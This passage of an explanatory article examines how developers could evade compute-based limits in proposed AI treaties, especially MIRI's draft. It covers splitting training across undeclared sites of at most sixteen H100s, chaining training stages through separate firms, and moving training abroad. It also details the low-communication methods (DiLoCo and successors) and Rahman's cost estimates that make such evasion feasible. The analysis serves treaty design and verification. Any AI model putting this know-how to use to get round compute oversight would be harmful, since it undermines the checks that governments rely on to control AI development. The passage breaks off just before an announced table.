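# Anti-circumvention clauses against splitting AI training across undeclared sites

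## Compute thresholds and the ways to stay beneath them

An anti-circumvention clause is a provision against conduct that complies with a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Tax codes, banking laws and arms control treaties contain such clauses, and an international agreement to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) may need one too. The most detailed proposals measure training by the amount of calculation it takes, but a developer can divide the calculation into pieces that each stay below the limit. The chips that do the work may be at undeclared sites, which are places that nobody has reported under the agreement, whether or not it required them to be reported.

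### Compute, chips and training runs

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A figure like 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) is a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. It has become a common yardstick, so a mixed collection of chips with sixteen times that speed counts as 16 H100-equivalents.

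Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the seconds they run, and the share of their top speed that they reach in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated this for sixteen H100s in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They assumed an 8-bit format, which about doubles the chip's speed, and half of the theoretical maximum speed. The sixteen chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The report contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability.

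A model consists largely of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the model performs well. The chips that do this usually work as a cluster, a set joined by a fast network so that it can share one job. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This broad definition covers pre-training, the long first stage on very large datasets, and post-training, the later stages that refine the model. It does not specify where one run ends and the next begins, and that gap matters a good deal for evasion.

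### Why regulators measure compute

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They limit compute instead because a developer can estimate it in advance, and the draft requires that estimate before any run of notable size begins. A numerical limit also prevents arguments over vague wording. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

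Compute thresholds are also attractive because compute needs hardware, which people can look for. AI chips are costly and specialised, few companies make them, and a large data centre is conspicuous because of its size and power draw. Scher and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect finding a site to become quite difficult below 100. These estimates are judgements that no search exercise has tested, but it is hard to dispute that smaller sites are harder to find, which gives an evader a reason to prefer many small sites to one big one.

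Compute is only a proxy for capability, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. The MIRI report relies on a historical estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later, which is below a ban set at 10^24 even without splitting the training. To address this, the draft restricts research into better algorithms. It also lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council agrees to keep it.

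### Thresholds in force and on paper

Two laws already attach duties to training compute. One is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, and therefore carries "systemic risk", once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold, treating a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025).

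California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the National Law Review notes that this sum includes affiliates' revenue. So California's legislators had already considered companies that divide themselves up, at least when measuring revenue. Under both laws, a developer may legally exceed the compute threshold but then takes on more obligations.

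The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need prior reporting, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. It does so because between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025, many of them public, and a treaty cannot recall those but might stop people from improving them much. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit was below what companies were already doing when the team proposed it. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same figures.

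Other proposals would set much higher thresholds. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and require registration of runs above 10^25. It would also limit how fast a system may run to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. Nobody can evade a cap on speed by taking longer, whereas a cap on total compute counts slow and fast runs the same.

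As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on training compute. The EU's AI Act binds 27 countries but sets no ceiling. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, which implies that none exists yet (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have agreed on other things. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents endorsed human involvement in major military decisions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September as voluntary and says it deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight.

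Calls for a limit have still multiplied. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" lines by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). In July 2026, Nobel laureates issued a declaration in Rome, and about two weeks later more than 1,300 AI developers and executives warned that they might be close to automating AI research (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Guterres has argued that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses are not enough (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause but wants coordination with China and legislation to slow frontier AI development (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Political prospects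 are poor. Trump turned down a slowdown in September, and *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that the executive behind the proposal concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second.

### Limits on runs and limits on sites

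The 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft applies to the total computation used in a training run, wherever and however slowly it happens. The draft also requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the amount in sixteen H100s), to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each country has 120 days to find and gather its clusters and submit a register of them, which it must then update at least every 90 days. This duty applies regardless of what the chips are doing. The owner of forty idle H100s in one building has to declare them, but someone with only eight does not, even if they train models day and night.

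The limit on sites is meant to make the limit on runs enforceable. Inspectors can't measure a run's total compute from outside a building, but they can count chips. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen partly because that many chips would need two years to reach the forbidden total. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule also affects almost no private owners. This reasoning holds for a site working alone, but ten such sites training together would reach the total in about ten weeks if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency.

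The European and Californian laws set thresholds for the compute used to train a model, not for the sites where it was trained, so a developer gains no legal advantage by spreading one run over ten buildings. Splitting by location becomes attractive only under an agreement that, like MIRI's, relies on counting the chips at each site.

### Three routes beneath a threshold

The most direct route is to divide a run among small sites. Each holds fewer chips than the limit, so no duty to declare arises, and inspectors never learn what the chips are for. Whether distant sites can train one model together at a tolerable cost is a technical matter, and the answer depends on how much data they must exchange. In law, though, this route does less than it seems to. The sites are still working on one model, and if their joint total passes 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ban on large runs applies just as it would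 in a single building. What the split defeats is the machinery for finding out. (The draft's definition of a cluster also takes in chips that are networked to perform workloads together, which may catch some of these arrangements.)

A developer can also divide the work among nominally separate firms. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and sells it to a second, which adds 9 × 10^22 FLOP of post-training and sells it to a third, which adds another 9 × 10^22. None of the three has exceeded the limit for its own stage, yet the finished model has used 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. Every stage is large enough to require approval, but the companies could disclose them all and inspectors might still approve each one, unless the rules required them to add the stages together. A rule on the subject has to distinguish companies with a common owner, which would appear to be evading the limit,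 from unrelated companies that trade models in the ordinary course of business.

A developer could also move training to another country. The draft obliges each state to refrain from oversized runs and not to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction". This clearly covers a domestic company, but it is much less clear whether it covers that company's foreign subsidiary when the subsidiary rents chips from a foreign owner in a state that never joined. The draft's main answer is to use export controls to keep chips out of such states altogether, so it depends on how well those controls work. Developers can also combine these methods, since a foreign subsidiary can rent several small sites as easily as one large one.

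### Breach, concealment and circumvention

People call all of this "cheating", but a treaty drafter needs narrower words. A breach is conduct that the treaty's specific terms forbid. A government laboratory that trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP commits a breach even if it does so in a declared data centre while inspectors watch.

Concealment means withholding information that the agreement entitles others to know. A firm that leaves a cluster of 64 H100s off the register is concealing it, even if the cluster only runs weather forecasts and does no forbidden training. The firm also breaches its duty under the agreement to declare the cluster.

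Circumvention defeats a rule's aim through conduct that its specific terms do not forbid. The chain of three companies is an example if the agreement assesses each stage separately. Every report is truthful and every number is within the limits, but the result is a model that the ban was meant to prevent. More inspectors would not help, because they would find only what the companies had already reported. The MIRI draft partly makes this distinction by naming disaggregating chips and concealing them as separate acts.

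Whether splitting a run counts as circumvention or a violation depends on the agreement's wording. An operator might spread a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP over thirty sites, each too small to need declaring. If the agreement considers only single sites, the operator has circumvented the rule and doesn't have to explain the run to anyone. If it adds the sites together, the same operator has exceeded the ban and also failed to declare a cluster.

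## How one model can be trained across distant sites

Sites that train one model together have to exchange data to keep their copies of it in sync. The standard method requires so much communication that the chips have to be in one place. Since 2023, researchers have cut this traffic by factors of several hundred or more, and several groups have trained models with tens of billions of parameters over the public internet.

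### Why ordinary training needs fast links

At each training step, a language model receives a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is a number that measures how wrong these predictions are. Software then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to shift all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

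The most common way to share this work is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Take eight groups, and write θ for the full list of parameters, g₁ to g₈ for the groups' gradients and γ for the size of the step. In its simplest form the update is

θ ← θ − γ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

All eight groups apply the same update, so their copies stay identical, and the result is what one very large machine would have produced. But at every step, each group has to send and receive a list of numbers as long as the model itself. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, also points out that no step can finish until every participant has finished, so one slow or broken device stalls the whole run.

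Sending a gradient between distant sites can take far longer than calculating it. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a model with 10 billion parameters is 160 gigabits. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) puts the calculation time for one training step of such a model at 0.8 seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed, at which sending that gradient once would take about 44 minutes. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI estimates that training this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

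Charles and colleagues also simulated how fast the links between sites would have to be for the chips to spend 95% of their time calculating. The 10-billion-parameter model needed 222 gigabits per second, and the 671-billion-parameter model needed 687. Networks inside data centres can reach similar speeds, but the 60-megabit-per-second connection is about 3,700 times slower than even the lower figure.

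### DiLoCo

A team at Google DeepMind got around this by letting each site train alone for a long time before communicating. In *DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) used 500 training steps between exchanges. With eight sites, one round goes as follows.

1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site takes 500 ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the data. Site i ends up with its own parameters, θᵢ.
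3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and sends the difference. The average is Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₈) / 8.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update the shared θ, and every site begins the next round from the result.

The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient. If it simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new model would be the plain average of the eight local ones, a technique known as federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues tried this and it performed poorly. What worked best was Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward. In its usual form, and with the settings they chose, it keeps a running total m and computes

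m ← 0.9 m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 (Δ + 0.9 m)

If the sites keep moving the parameters in the same direction for many rounds, m approaches 10Δ, and each update becomes seven times as large as it would be with plain averaging. Movements that reverse from one round to the next are not amplified this way.

In the main experiment each site took 64,000 inner steps, which would have required 64,000 exchanges with data parallelism but required only 128 with DiLoCo. Each exchange is the same size as before, so total traffic falls 500-fold. For the 10-billion-parameter model above, 500 steps take about 400 seconds to compute. Sending the difference takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit link, which is tolerable, but 44 minutes at 60 megabits per second. DiLoCo alone therefore made it plausible to join data centres with decent connections, but ordinary internet lines were still too slow for a model of that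 size.

The first results came from very small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises with the loss, so lower is better. Their 150-million-parameter model reached 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 with ordinary data parallelism, using the same amount of data and computation. Training at a single site, with the same total work spread over eight times as many steps, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Dividing the work among sites therefore made training faster but produced a somewhat worse model for the same total work.

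The method also tolerated unreliable connections. When the researchers made each site miss half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Adding more sites helped little. Each extra site in these tests did its own computation, so going from 8 sites to 64 multiplied the total computation by eight, but perplexity only fell from 15.02 to 14.96. This suggests that combining a great many tiny sites may bring little benefit, although a 150-million-parameter model may be a poor guide to large ones.

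### How the penalty changes with size

Charles and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training models of increasing size with both methods, tuning each carefully, and synchronising the DiLoCo copies every 30 steps. Unlike in the 2023 tests, the total amount of training data stayed the same however many copies shared it. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, it was 0.7% higher at the smaller size and 0.1% lower at the larger.

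They summarised their data in a formula for the loss L, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Each doubling of the number of copies thus raises the loss by about 0.8%. Loss falls slowly with model size, so by the same formula a developer would need a model about 8.5% larger to make up for this. The amount of training data grows with the model, so the larger model would take roughly 18% more compute.

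The team then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings that the formulas predicted. At 10 billion, ordinary training reached a loss of 2.090, DiLoCo with two copies reached 2.086, and DiLoCo with four copies reached 2.096. The team regards its predictions as confirmed, which is fair for two copies but less clear for four. The curves it fitted separately for each method cross at about 4 billion parameters, so four copies should have beaten ordinary training beyond that size. Instead, their loss was 0.18% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. It is still unclear whether this small penalty disappears in larger models.

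By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. The 10-billion-parameter model was trained on 200 billion tokens, so it used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is slightly above the threshold at which the MIRI draft would require approval, and far below its ban at 10^24 FLOP.

### Smaller and smoother exchanges

Plain DiLoCo leaves the link between sites idle for hundreds of steps, then all the sites send their full differences at once while their chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They split the model into fragments of three layers (a language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below) and synchronised one fragment at a time. They also let the chips continue training while a fragment was in transit and shortened each transmitted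 number to four bits.

One test used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 25 billion tokens. Data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes, while the streaming method, which synchronised every 100 steps, exchanged 1.1 terabytes. Less frequent exchanges cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and shorter numbers cut it by another factor of four. The loss was 2.67 for data parallelism and 2.66 for streaming. The team calculated that over a one-gigabit link the run would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 53 minutes with streaming, compared with 40 minutes on an infinitely fast network. With ten times as much training text, both methods reached a loss of 2.45.

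Simulations in the same paper suggest that links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second would keep the chips busy 95% of the time when training models of up to 100 billion parameters. Larger models don't need much faster links, because each training step takes longer to calculate, which leaves more time for the data to travel.

Another way to save is to send only the most important part of each update. DeMo, which Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma introduced in 2024, still communicates at every step but transmits only the fastest-changing components. SparseLoCo combines the same idea with DiLoCo's rare exchanges. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how it works. Each site keeps a list e of everything it has not yet sent. At the end of a round it adds its new difference to a slightly shrunken copy of that list, sends a compressed selection s, and stores the rest:

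u = 0.95 e + Δᵢ

s = the largest entries of u, rounded to 2 bits each

e ← u − s

The list matters because a change too small to be selected in one round can build up over several rounds until it is. The software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and selects the 64 largest entries in each. Each entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks to 896 bits. At the full 32 bits per number, it would have taken 131,072 bits, 146 times as much. Lidin and colleagues also synchronised only every 30 steps. Together, the two methods cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full gradients at every step.

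### Sites that do not wait for one another

All these versions of DiLoCo require the sites to keep pace with each other, which is hard to do if some have older chips or lose their connection. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their system, each site trains continuously while a central program, the syncer, collects fragments of the model in the background. The syncer can proceed with an update from a single site, but it waits briefly for more sites if there is time to spare. It then gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since their last update.

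The brief wait was essential in a test on a 2-billion-parameter model. The team combined two types of Google chip, the slower of which lagged by 18%, and added further random variation. The average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 without the wait, but only to 37.0 with it, and the wait left no site idle.

The largest tests used eight groups of chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The system also matched data parallelism on a 9-billion-parameter model trained on far less text. When the researchers simulated the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, the eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could drop and replace failed chips.

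The researchers also let extra groups of chips join and leave during training, as might happen if a developer borrowed spare capacity at night. This cut training time by up to 38% for the same total compute and did not lower test scores. A split run therefore doesn't need a fixed list of sites or even the same kind of chip at each one.

### Runs over the public internet

These experiments come from Google, which has excellent networks. Smaller organisations have trained models over ordinary internet connections, partly to show that people without a large data centre can do so. Enough has been published about three runs to estimate their compute with the six-operations rule.

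| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s in total | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

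INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers and synchronised every 100 steps. According to Lidin and colleagues, each round took about 38 minutes of calculation and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the chips were calculating 82% of the time. Psyche Consilience, from Nous Research, used DeMo.

Covenant-72B is the most informative of the three because its organisers did not choose who took part. They coordinated the run through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which paid participants for their contributions. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and on average 17 contributed to each round. Each uploaded its compressed update to a commercial cloud storage service, and the others downloaded it from there, so participants never needed to connect to each other directly. To guard against cheating, a validator applied individual updates to the model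 and measured whether the loss improved. It penalised participants whose update helped less on the data assigned to them than on other data, a sign that they had copied someone else's work.

Each round took 20 minutes of calculation and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The paper lists the participants' connection speeds as at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but those figures look too low. Under the compression scheme described above, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. The times would roughly fit if the figures were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster than stated.

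The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. This was slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the model scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distance. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), users would have been happy with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

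Compute alone did not guarantee a good result. The Psyche checkpoint used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet it scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%.

Covenant-72B used just under half the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so eight equal about 18 H100s, slightly more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft would let a site hold without declaring it. INTELLECT-1's nodes, with eight H100s each, would have stayed below that limit.

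### Dividing the model itself

In INTELLECT-1, Psyche and Covenant-72B, every participant held the entire model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* explains that this limits the model to a size that fits in the smallest participant's memory. That memory must also hold the optimiser, which stores two further numbers for every parameter. In the streaming paper, Douillard and colleagues calculate that a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1,117 gigabytes for its parameters and optimiser. That is most of the memory that the MIRI draft allows at an undeclared site, and the intermediate results of training have to fit as well.

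The alternative is to give each site only some of the layers. The first site processes a batch of text through its layers and passes the results to the next site, and this continues through the last layer. The gradients then travel back through the sites in reverse order. No site needs room for the whole model, but the sites have to communicate during every training step, and the traffic depends on how much text they process. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token. For a batch of 192 texts of 2,048 tokens each, this is more than 6 gigabytes in each direction between each pair of neighboring sites. Sending this much data over the internet is impractical without heavy compression, which the Protocol Models method from the company Pluralis is designed to provide.

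Pluralis used its training software in a public run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. The model is much smaller than Covenant-72B, but participants needed only hardware that many people own.

Macrocosmos's Orion-100B run used a larger model, with 100 billion parameters spread across 48 A100s, Nvidia's generation before the H100, in five American data centres. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the run reached about 65% of the speed of a centralised one and calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. It is the largest by number of parameters, but almost certainly not by compute. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 48 of them would have to run at full theoretical speed for a year to match the compute used to train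 Covenant-72B. The 48 chips amount to about 15 H100-equivalents.

Developers of systems for training one model across distant sites often advertise parameter counts, which can mislead. For example, 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a 2025 training framework, with the figure of 107 billion parameters. That is the size of model the software can handle, and it doesn't mean anyone has used the software to finish training a model that large.

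### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which the text already exists and nearly all the computation goes into gradients. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, the model generates many attempts at a problem, such as writing a piece of code or a proof, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

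Generating the attempts, known as rollouts, needs very little communication. Each generating machine needs a copy of the model, but it computes no gradients and doesn't need to contact the other generating machines. It sends back only text. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, whereas the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The generating machines have to download new parameters now and then, which would take about 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second. They can keep using the old copy during the download if the training method tolerates slightly outdated samples. They also need much less memory than machines that train the model, because they don't store the optimiser state.

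Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025. Contributors' machines in different parts of the world generated the rollouts, while a separate group of chips computed the gradients. That group still needs fast internal links or one of the low-communication methods, but it can be much smaller than the whole run.

How much smaller depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the total. If it keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every six used in training, or 77% of the total. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that much of the compute in a very large future run would go to rollouts and to producing artificial training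 data, both of which are easier to divide than pretraining. Most of a run's computation could then happen on machines that never adjust a parameter, so a treaty has to specify whether their work counts towards the limit.

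## How large a run small sites could add up to

Simple arithmetic gives the number of small sites that could break a limit on training compute. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format, and 40% of top speed is a reasonable figure for a large training run. Sixteen H100s are the most that the MIRI draft allows at an undeclared site. In a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) they perform

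16 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Five such sites would reach the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP within a year, and 500 would reach 10^26.

Training in an 8-bit format halves these numbers, because an H100 then performs twice as many operations per second. The draft counts all of those operations towards its limit on runs. But it measures a site's size by multiplying speed by the number of bits, so the faster 8-bit arithmetic doesn't make a site count as larger.

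### Losses from working apart

These totals assume that scattered chips are as useful as chips in one building. To estimate how far they fall short, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a well-funded developer using sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents and internet lines of 100 megabits per second. Rahman, who works at MIRI, multiplies the operations that the chips perform by an efficiency factor with four parts:

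η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from training separately for H steps between exchanges. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α shrinks as models grow. A model with 250 billion parameters has an α of about 0.05, so 50 separate steps leave about 91% of the value.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman puts it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on the results of Covenant-72B.
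- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the modelled runs.
- η_act applies only if sites divide the model's layers among themselves and have to compress the intermediate results.

Epoch AI made a simpler estimate from the experiments by Charles and colleagues. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, training across 10,000 sites would take six times the compute of training on a single cluster. With 34 sites, the compute would keep 50% of its value under this rule, compared with 37% under Rahman's model. Both estimates are long extrapolations. Rahman's coefficients come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and his model applies them to as many as 250 times more copies.

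The draft counts every operation a run performs, whether or not it is useful, so five inefficient sites would break the ban as soon as five efficient ones, but would produce a worse model.

The draft's memory limit was a late addition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the first version forbade split runs but, by limiting only computing speed, left them feasible. For instance, a site with 50 older A100 chips would stay just under the speed limit and have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. A memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes cuts the largest model that fits at one site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Rahman estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about 50% more.

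However, 91 billion parameters is close to the ideal size for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so the memory limit hardly affects a run that only just exceeds the ban's threshold. The limit reduces efficiency more as the run grows, because the developer has to keep training on more text with a model that is too small to make good use of it.

**Bandwidth.** In Rahman's model, a network that does the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion of hardware at 10 megabits per second, 34 sites and $31 million at 100 megabits, and 16 sites and $13 million at one gigabit. A slow connection would be a serious obstacle, but a developer who has put several hundred thousand dollars of chips in a building can afford a fast one. The cheapest sites at one gigabit hold sixteen H100s each, so they also comply with the memory limit.

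**Failures.** Rahman cites Meta's record for Llama 3.1-405B, which works out to one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a network of 500 sites would have about four failures a day. If each failure took a site offline for three days, about 2% of the sites would be idle at any time. The software can cope with that. In small-scale tests, *Agora* found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange.

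*Agora* also measured the combined cost of slow links and unreliable machines in a real run. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For the same computing power, they processed 63% as much text as an H100 cluster would have.

### The networks in Rahman's model

Rahman assumes that most chips use 8-bit arithmetic and that the evader trains for 740 days. A single site then performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the annual figure above. The table lists the model's cheapest networks at 100 megabits per second. The first column gives their output after the losses in η. The fourth column also accounts for a poor balance between model size and amount of training text, and gives the compute one well-run cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

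| Output after losses | Sites | Chips at each site | Equally good single-cluster run | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 16 H100s | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200s | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 101 | 16 GH200s | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $91 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

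The two middle rows would no longer escape registration, because sixteen GH200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory, hold 2,304 gigabytes. The first row would still escape it.

At 8 × 10^23 FLOP each, the 4,706 sites could perform nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but their modeled total is only 10^26. The efficiency factor explains only a small part of the gap. Each pair of sites shares one model, so the chips probably spend most of their time waiting for data from the other site. Faster lines would shorten the wait, so this row is the least reliable guide to what an evader would need.

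It also assumes an enormous supply of text. Rahman concedes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of distinct tokens. But the last row implies about 235 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI described in 2025 as the largest model with known training details, used just over 30 trillion. An evader would have to repeat text many times, and the model would be worse than the table suggests.

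Even on Rahman's figures, the run would be modest by current standards. It would be equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could already do 23 such runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

### How long an evader would wait

The 740 days come from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

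T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money overtakes one who started early. Rahman calculates a limit on useful run length of about four and a half months at current rates, while Epoch AI separately estimates about nine. Rahman expects the limit to be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. A successful agreement would thus make slow, hidden runs more worthwhile, because developers would miss less progress while a run continued.

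Rahman argues that the conclusions hold even if fear of discovery limits runs to six months. That is true of the larger networks, which could still reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. But the two-site network would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in six months, so an evader would need six or seven sites to reach the threshold in that time.

### Newer chips and smaller sites

Newer chips do not automatically let a site do more, because the draft sets its limit in H100-equivalents. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system performs 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so seven would fit under the speed limit. But seven would hold 1,344 gigabytes, which exceeds the memory limit, so a site could have only six. If the limit were sixteen chips of any kind, a site could more than double its computing power by upgrading.

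Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents. The next table takes a one-year run and applies Epoch AI's rule for the penalty from adding sites. The rounded figures leave out losses from poor connections and small models.

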